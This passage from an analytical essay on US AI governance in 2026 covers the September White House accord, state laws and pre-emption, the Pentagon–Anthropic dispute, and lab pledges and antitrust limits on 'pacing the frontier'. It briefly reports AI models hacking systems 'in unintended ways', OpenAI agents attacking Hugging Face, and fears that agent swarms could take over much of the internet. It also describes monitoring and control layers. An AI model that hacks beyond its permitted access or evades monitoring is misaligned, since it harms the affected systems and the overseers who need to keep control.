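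*MIT Technology Review* had done a smaller check after one year, asking the seven original signatories what they had done. According to Wang and colleagues, six replied, and there was more evidence of progress on testing and watermarks than on sharing information or public reporting.

### The accord of September 2026

President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but the 2023 commitments stayed in place and his administration sought more voluntary deals. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. In June Trump ordered a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. Semafor's *white house silent on public release of its ai framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google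 and Meta had seen no details before the White House briefed them, and the White House would not say whether it would publish the text. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of organisations asked for the framework's release because Congress was writing its own rules.

The accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September was public from the start. Jensen Huang signed for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Dario Amodei for Anthropic and Greg Brockman, the company's president, for OpenAI. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text, which commits each company to four "layers of controls and audits":

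1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must ensure that models do not hack into systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that problems get fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same things.
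4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the wording about hacking follows incidents that three of the signatories had disclosed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, penalties or supervising agency, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. It also doesn't define who counts as independent, what an auditor must test, or what a board must do about a serious finding. Each company may choose and pay its own auditor and keep the report secret.

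Even good audits might do less than their supporters hope, because the accord doesn't limit the pace of development. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that each spend half of their compute on making models more capable and 5 per cent on safety research, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If audits led all three to raise the safety share to 25 per cent, they would also develop AI faster, and the chance would fall only to 54 per cent. Adding a common rule on pace would lower it to 4 per cent. The 75 per cent starting figure is an assumption, and the model does not cover how well auditors or boards do their work. But the results give a reason to expect that companies will use some of any gain in safety to go faster.

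### Dates for the accord

On 3 December 2026 officials from the administration's AI task force met the signatories to discuss how to carry out the accord. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, attended in xAI's place. The White House then announced four milestones, which CNA (2026) reports with their exact verbs:

| Deadline | Milestone | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | Commitment |
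| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | Commitment, but only to announce a process |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Commitment |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Aim |

No deadline has passed yet, so it is too early to judge compliance. The first two deadlines will be easy to check if the companies name their auditors and publish their processes. But the auditors may start work a month before the minimum standards exist, and the milestones include no date for a finished audit. The weakest promise concerns the board committee, which could force managers to act on bad news.

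A public promise can still create some legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive customers, and Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, suggests that it could do so against a signatory that broke its promises. That gives companies a reason both to keep their promises and to make them vague. The FTC was already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies when they signed. The inquiry has produced no public findings so far, but it adds to what a company might expect to face if it refused to cooperate with Washington.

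### State laws and the price of a single standard

States have posed most of the legal threat to AI companies, although the companies have won concessions from them too. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required outside audits and let the state sue developers whose models caused catastrophic harm. Its sponsor had already dropped plans for a new agency, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In 2025 he signed a law that protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but does not require outside audits.

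New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, followed a similar path. The legislature had approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul obtained changes that cut these maximums to $1 million and $3 million and brought the text closer to California's.

Illinois then included outside audits in its own frontier AI law. A company that gets a clause removed from a California bill may therefore face the same clause in Illinois or any of the other 48 states. This is one reason some companies now want Congress to override state laws with a single statute, which is known as *federal pre-emption*.

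Suppose each state law costs a company 2, and a national statute that required audits and replaced the state laws would cost 5. The company would prefer two state laws to the statute, but would prefer the statute to three. If the states copied one another, so that each law after the first added only 0.5, three laws would cost 3 and the company would prefer to keep them. New York may therefore have reduced what companies would give up for pre-emption by moving towards California's text. Companies would still value protection against future laws, though, and Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) reports that major technology firms were increasingly lobbying for a national standard by May 2026.

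The Trump administration first tried to get pre-emption without offering much in return. The Senate rejected a freeze on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1 in 2025, and an attempt to put one in a defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for legislation to override them. Moore & Van Allen's *White House Executive Order* (2025) explains that a leaked draft had no exceptions, but the final order exempted child safety and a few other subjects from the proposed legislation. The order also told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with AI laws it considered onerous. The lawsuits and the funding threat were attempts to make refusing pre-emption worse for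 the states, but an executive order can't repeal a state law.

In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a trade. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), their draft would bar states from regulating how companies build AI but let them keep regulating its use. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. The auditors would have full access to records, staff and systems, and each violation could cost up to $1 million a day. Both the bar on state regulation and the audit duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

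OpenAI has made a similar offer in its blueprint for a federal framework, which includes tests for severe risks, comparable reports, outside audits and a rule linking government purchases to compliance. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that these requirements depend on prior steps that the blueprint does not spell out. Amodei has also proposed legislation.

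House Democrats rejected the Obernolte–Trahan draft within hours, according to Tech Times. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan is reworking a later bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only state laws *less* strict than the federal one. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. They would make the bill much less attractive to companies, since stricter states could still impose additional duties.

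The new majorities can't easily impose that version either. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but overriding a presidential veto takes 290 and 67 if everyone votes. If talks fail, the state laws remain, which suits supporters of strict rules better than it suits the companies. Democrats will also control 30 governorships, and Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress. Companies that want one national standard will probably have to offer more for it than they would have in June.

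### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments also bargain with AI companies as customers. In July 2025 the US defence department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms ruled out using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until 27 February to agree.

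The department could turn to OpenAI, Google or xAI, but Claude was already running on its classified networks and replacing it would take months. Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, which was small compared with its revenue, so officials threatened further measures. They might label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which could cost it business with other military contractors, or use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to compel it to supply the department. Amodei replied that the threats were contradictory because they treated Claude as both a danger and essential to national security.

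Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the defence department six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label the same day. That night OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department and said it contained similar principles on surveillance and weapons. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

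The department said it did not want to use AI for either of the forbidden purposes. If so, the two sides were mainly arguing about who decides what is allowed, and a contract that referred to existing law might have suited both. OpenAI's agreement suggests that the department would accept some such wording. But Anthropic thought the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible, so a promise to obey the law was worth less to it.

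The dispute also shows why a threat has to be believable. Suppose Anthropic valued its two limits at 4, the contract at 1, and avoiding the label at 5. If it thought the label had a 40 per cent chance of surviving in court, it would expect to lose 3 by refusing, less than the limits were worth, so it would keep them. At 80 per cent, it would expect to lose 5 and would give way. Both sides also had to go on dealing with each other, as Sebenius would expect of a government and a company based in its country. Seven months later, Amodei signed the White House accord alongside Trump.

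### A step towards law or a substitute for it

The dispute with the Pentagon produced no agreement to judge, but the five questions can be put to the two sets of White House promises and, for comparison, a state law:

| | 2023 commitments | September 2026 accord | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative | An uncertain prospect of federal rules | State laws, and possible action by Congress or the FTC | A veto, or the stricter bill |
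| What they traded | Eight broad promises, with no stated return | Four layers of control, with no stated return | Lower fines and wording closer to California's, for the governor's signature |
| Whose approval it needed | Each company | Each company | The legislature and the governor |
| How to check it | What companies choose to publish | Auditors the companies hire, with no duty to publish | Published frameworks and incident reports, backed by fines |
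| Conduct changed | More disclosure, some of which would have happened anyway | None known yet | Too early to tell |

People who see voluntary deals as a step towards law can point to the accord's text, in which the signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps". According to National Law Review, the accord may matter more as a model for regulation than as regulation. Something similar has already happened with safety frameworks. At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies promised to write these frameworks, and twelve had done so by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that new legislation increasingly builds them into reporting duties. Legislators can more easily require what companies already say they do, and the companies can hardly call it impossible.

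The promises can instead be read as a substitute for law. When Trump signed the accord, he said that AI companies should police themselves. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates voluntary commitments as failing most of its criteria, because the companies define the risks, judge their own performance and rewrite the promises when they like. Turning such promises into law can also preserve their weaknesses. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and found many of the commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them, so a law that only requires a company to publish and follow its framework may require very little.

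Each reading fits a different level of government. More than three years after the first White House commitments, Congress has not turned them into a statute, while California and New York have made safety frameworks compulsory and Illinois has added audits. The commitments may have helped state legislators by giving them a text to start from, but they don't seem to have brought a federal law closer. Some companies have asked for a federal law because of the growing number of state laws, which they mostly did not want.

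## How rival AI companies have tried to agree with one another

A developer that holds back a model for safety reasons may lose customers to one that doesn't. Developers therefore have a reason to bargain with one another as well as with governments. Since 2023 they have exchanged information and made similar promises, and in 2026 they began to talk publicly about slowing down together.

### Five conditions for cooperation

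In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued that competition could lead AI companies to spend too little on safety, even if all of them would prefer a more careful industry. They named five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

- developers trust one another to cooperate
- all gain a lot if everyone cooperates
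- all lose a lot if nobody does
- a developer that cooperates alone loses little
- a developer that defects alone gains little

Each condition corresponds to one number in the earlier race game. Joint restraint again gives a developer *C*, racing alone *T* and a mutual race *R*. Let *S* be what it gets by holding back alone. A developer that sees a chance *q* that its rival will hold back should do the same if

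*q* ≥ (*R* − *S*)/((*R* − *S*) + (*C* − *T*))

In the stag hunt with a 60 per cent chance of catastrophe, *C* was 5, *T* 4, *R* 2 and *S* 0, which gives the earlier requirement of two-thirds. Raising *C* or *S* by one point, or lowering *T* or *R* by one, cuts the requirement to one-half. Rivals that don't trust each other can therefore still cooperate if something changes the payoffs. But in a prisoner's dilemma, where *T* is above *C*, no amount of trust is enough.

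### Promises from 2023 to early 2026

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. By the five conditions, this was an easy agreement for rivals to make. A company that warns others about a new way to trick chatbots loses little even if they never share anything in return. Like the incident channel between the United States and China, the agreement leaves every member free to train models as fast as before.

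The companies promised more at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen of them, including China's Zhipu AI, said they would publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025. Each framework would set thresholds for severe risk, and a company that couldn't keep a model's risk below them would not develop or release the model. Four more companies signed later. They all endorsed the same text, but each wrote its own framework and chose its own thresholds, so the result was closer to separate promises than to a common rule.

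xAI had only a draft ready for Paris and finished it in August 2025. The same month, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing details of its safety tests, though Google said it was meeting its commitments. The twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined scored between 8 and 35 per cent on their criteria. Almost none specified a capability threshold at which the company would pause development, which was the hardest part of the Seoul promise.

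Some companies also made their promises depend on rivals. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, but it replaced that policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

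Anthropic's change makes sense under the fourth condition. A company that stops alone may lose its position without making the world much safer, since the others carry on. But if every company adopted Anthropic's new rule, at most one would ever have to pause. None would have to pause in a close race, when rivals have the most reason to cut corners. The change also hurts trust, because rivals have now seen the company best known for its pledge to pause withdraw that pledge.

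Anthropic made another conditional pledge in June, this time to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses it as a promise the company will never have to keep, because one rival will always refuse. That is a fair prediction, but a conditional pledge is easy to make and could still be useful in a stag hunt, where each side only wants assurance that the others will join. The pledge can give that assurance only if someone can tell whether the others have slowed down.

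### The September exchange

Supporters of a slowdown used the phrase "pacing the frontier" in an open letter in July 2026, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei adopted it on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for going slower. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over much of the internet.

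Amodei didn't propose to stop training. He wanted developers to take enough time to make their models safe and hoped to gain a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
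3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The law firm Holland & Knight notes that this step requires no coordination between competitors. It is also the most directly relevant to trust, because evaluators could confirm that a company was doing what it had promised.

OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that he agreed about pacing and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply fully endorsed the plan. Musk then added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Alberto's *The AI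 Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

None of the four industry leaders named a limit, a date or a consequence for going too fast, though newspapers could reasonably describe what they said as an agreement to slow down. Two companies made the same promise about evaluators, and either could withdraw it without breaking an agreement with the other.

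By the end of November, Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi welcomes both companies' commitments but says neither has given evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect its intellectual property. Coe and Vaynman found the same obstacle in arms control.

Outside evaluators may also be too close to the companies that give them access. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator that earns $200 million a year from one client has a strong reason not to upset it. Amodei compares evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors matter only because the government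 can impose serious penalties.

### A standards body without a regulator

Later in September, the news site The Information reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning an organisation tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays the report without independent confirmation. The three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for pre-release testing and incident reports, and would certify outside auditors.

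The companies modelled their planned AI body on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Brokers that deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them and is overseen by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The plans for the AI body, by contrast, included no government oversight and did not yet specify what it could do to a member that broke its rules. The companies had first wanted a body under federal oversight, but a draft executive order to create one didn't win enough support inside the Trump administration.

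Without legal powers, the Standards Authority would have to make membership worth having. Suppose that following its standards costs a company 3 and that a certificate attracts business worth 1. The company will join only if the standards are weak enough to cost it less than 1. If federal agencies bought only from certified developers, and their business was worth another 4, the company would join and accept the full standards. The authority therefore needs some help from government or large customers, even if no government official sits on its board.

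### The statements of 30 November

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November after raising $81.3 billion, the largest public offering in history. Eleven days later, Amodei announced further voluntary steps and outlined a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic was delaying *pretraining* of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of data. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. Anthropic wanted better safeguards first. It had already moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continued.

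Anthropic acted unilaterally, and outsiders can't easily check the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. But the same post gives some evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in an investor filing on 26 October, and a false statement there could have brought legal trouble. The filing also warned that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors, which is the risk that Askell, Brundage and Hadfield had in mind. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the day of the essay, but a stock index was adding the company that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay.

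Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants a law that would require every frontier developer to wait longer, about 60 to 90 days, when its new model is significantly more powerful. If a company produced a new model every 180 days and could do no useful work while it waited, the 14-day rule would lengthen the cycle by 8 per cent and the proposed law by 33 to 50 per cent. The true effect would be smaller, because staff and older models would keep working.

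The law Amodei outlines would require risk assessments, independent tests and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also limit AI's role in building its successors and forbid companies from training or releasing models above certain capability levels without adequate safeguards. A regulator would set those levels and could block a dangerous release. He now says only a law can make every company comply.

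A few hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. These limits would rise as safety methods improve. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards, and for the first threshold it would mainly have to show that people can still monitor its models. They add that OpenAI paused some of its work in September at "a real competitive cost". They also describe low trust between labs, writing that OpenAI makes safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards".

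OpenAI favours *perplexity* as a shared measure, used alongside other tests. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between when it predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of one-eighth has a perplexity of 8.

Companies' perplexity figures are hard to compare because their models divide text differently. Suppose two models give the same page the same overall probability, but one splits it into 200 pieces and the other into 250. If the first has a perplexity of 7.4, the second has one of 5.0, though neither predicts the page better. Developers could correct for this by scoring each character instead of each piece, but they would still have to agree on a text and keep it out of their training data. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that the figures are hard to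 compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* ("OpenAI proposes to limit how far AI can surpass people"). The article adds that OpenAI's figures come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common yardstick, and both companies want developers to prove their safeguards before they pass a threshold. Anthropic wants Congress and a regulator to decide the rules, while OpenAI's statement relies on shared standards and doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a violator. Altman called it "a high-level idea" in a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The statement doesn't mention government, but OpenAI probably doesn't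 oppose a government role, since its *a blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June, had said that no one company should decide the pace of AI.

The two statements are still parallel proposals. Both companies could support a law that combined them, but neither has promised the other anything.

### When agreeing to slow down is illegal

American competition law gives the companies a reason to avoid making promises to each other about the pace of AI development. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds of agreement between competitors automatically, or *per se*, including price fixing and agreements to limit output. They judge most others under the *rule of reason*, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a limit on output,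 and that a safety motive would be unlikely to save the agreement if the court saw it only as such a limit.

A joint slowdown is legally suspect because rivals can profit from it even if it makes nobody safer. Suppose two developers each earn 100 from subscribers. Building a better model costs 15 and wins customers worth 20 from a rival that doesn't build one. If both build, neither wins customers and each is left with 85. If they agree to wait, each keeps 100, and subscribers pay the same for an older model. The companies would have reason to sign such an agreement whether or not the new model was dangerous, so their willingness to sign is little evidence of their motives.

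Two Supreme Court cases show that a good cause may do little to protect an agreement among competitors. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous. In 1990 it ruled against lawyers who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until fees went up, although higher fees might have improved the defence those clients received.

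Existing protections cover only part of what the companies want:

| What rivals might do together | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Carry out joint safety research | The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees the rule of reason. Partners that notify the government face ordinary damages instead of triple damages. |
| Set standards through an independent body | A 2004 law gives similar protection to the body if its procedures are open and balanced, but not to the companies that take part. |
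| Ask Congress to slow everyone down | Generally lawful, even if the law they want would hurt competitors. |
| Agree on a limit to their own training | No clear protection. The research act excludes most limits on what partners study outside the joint project. |

A company can ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a plan, but a favourable answer doesn't stop private parties from suing. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the prospect of antitrust scrutiny may deter even demonstrably useful joint tests and information sharing. This fear can remain after careful legal advice, since a company may prefer to avoid years in court even if it expects to win.

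The first lawsuit came within days of Amodei's essay. According to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), a class action accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. To win, the plaintiffs must prove an agreement, and similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough by itself. The executives' quick public replies may help the plaintiffs, but Musk's remark that research was unlikely to slow will not, nor will the lack of any named limit.

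Vague parallel statements are legally safer for AI companies because they bind nobody, but for the same reason they give rivals little assurance about what a company will do. A precise limit with inspections and penalties would provide that assurance, but it would also be the clearest evidence of an illegal agreement.

### Whether to grant an exemption

Amodei wrote in September that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging, and will require government support". In a footnote he mentioned government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller (2026) reads this as a request for permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development.

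OpenAI isn't waiting for an antitrust exemption. It promised to admit evaluators without one, decided to publish its perplexity figures, and in November, without mentioning antitrust law, called on developers to work together on standards. These steps are mostly lawful already, but a joint limit on capability might not be, and OpenAI hasn't explained how companies could adopt one without an exemption or a statute.

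Critics distrust the company's request. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse, although they too want AI safety talks to go ahead in some form. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition can cause a race to the bottom but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when the company asking was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares.

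The critics are right that companies can do most of the useful work without an antitrust exemption, including admitting evaluators, sharing warnings, publishing test results, doing joint safety research and lobbying for a law. The case for an exemption is strong only for an agreement to limit the pace of AI development, and only while Congress fails to pass such a limit, because a limit imposed by statute isn't an agreement between competitors.

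A narrow exemption has precedents. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US government used the Defense Production Act to shield medical suppliers that coordinated under federal supervision. A similar arrangement for AI could cover capability thresholds but not prices, require officials to attend every meeting, require the terms to be published, and expire after a year. Once a limit was lawful, the companies could also write it into a contract that an American court could enforce, an advantage that no deal between great powers has.

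### Outsiders and the gains from restraint

Meta belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and signed the White House accord, but it isn't one of the three companies behind the planned Standards Authority. Its head of AI, Alexandr Wang, has said that people must not hand society over to AI, according to UA.News, but that statement doesn't commit Meta to slowing down. If the others held back and Meta didn't, it would be a free rider like those in the earlier ten-state example.

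Seventeen Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, signed their own set of safety promises in December 2024 under a Chinese industry alliance. But Amodei's second step covers only companies in democratic countries, and he combines it with tighter limits on chips and measures to stop the copying of American models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. China's *Global Times*, as quoted by Alberto, called the plan an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". Its reaction is unsurprising, since the plan asks American companies to slow down only if China doesn't catch up, and gives Chinese companies no reason to join.

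Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, can delay a release, but afterwards they can't withdraw the model or control how others build on it. A limit that applied only to companies with closed models might move some customers to open ones. Slowing the leaders would also slow any follower that mostly picks up their advances, like the one in Gan's model, but not outsiders that rely on their own research.

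Some critics think leading AI companies want restraint because they would benefit from it. An article in The American Conservative predicts that new rules will stifle start-ups that can't afford compliance, and suggests that open models may be the long-term threat closed developers worry about most. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* accuses Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of *regulatory capture*, in which an industry shapes rules to protect itself, and says his main aim is to limit open models.

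Part of the charge is hard to deny, because a company that already employs hundreds of safety researchers can meet a new standard more cheaply than one that employs none. Critics gained another argument in October, when someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. One of the company's senior lobbyists then promised to revise the text, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws, according to UA.News, which cites a Semafor report.

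Some of what Amodei asks for would hurt Anthropic too. As thezvi quotes him, he now wants states to stay free to pass stricter safety laws, and companies that obey the federal law to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company seeking only protection would have asked for the opposite. The economist Alex Tabarrok, whom UA.News cites, also doubts the charge of regulatory capture. He reasons that capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, whereas the public is watching this debate closely and mostly distrusts the industry.

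Anthropic can sincerely fear its technology and still profit from rules that govern it. A rule's wording is a better guide than its backers' motives to whether it favors the leading companies. If duties apply only above a high level of capability, small developers are exempt until they build systems that capable. If evaluators come from a body that the leading companies neither pay nor run, newcomers have less reason to fear them. Amodei's outline could pass the first test, depending on where the regulator sets the thresholds. The planned Standards Authority looks weaker on the second, since three market leaders would found it and it would certify the auditors.

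### The five questions among rivals

| | Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement | Seoul commitments | Evaluator pledges, September 2026 | Anthropic's pretraining delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Agreement | One text, separate promises | Parallel pledges | Unilateral act |
| Alternative | Each company learns of threats alone | Company policies, or earlier regulation | Internal checks only | Start training in November |
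| What they traded | Warnings for warnings | Similar promises, with no stated return | OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise | Nothing |
| Whose approval it needed | Each member | Each company | Each company | Anthropic's own leaders |
| How to check it | Members can see what they receive | Published frameworks | Evaluators' reports, if they can publish freely | Mostly Anthropic's word, with some support from its filing |
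| Conduct changed | More channels for warnings, with little public evidence of their use | More written policies, few clear points at which to pause | Some outside access, less than promised | A later start, by its own account |

AI companies have given up the most through steps they took alone. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model for four months. OpenAI says its September pause was costly too. Neither company got any restraint from the other in return. If each had agreed to delay on condition that the other did, they might have gained more safety for the same sacrifice, but antitrust law makes that kind of agreement dangerous.

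The evaluators could make even unilateral restraint more useful. If the evaluators inside Anthropic could report when pretraining began and which safeguards had improved by then, OpenAI would no longer have to rely on Anthropic's own account. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, but so far it alone decides how much progress is enough.
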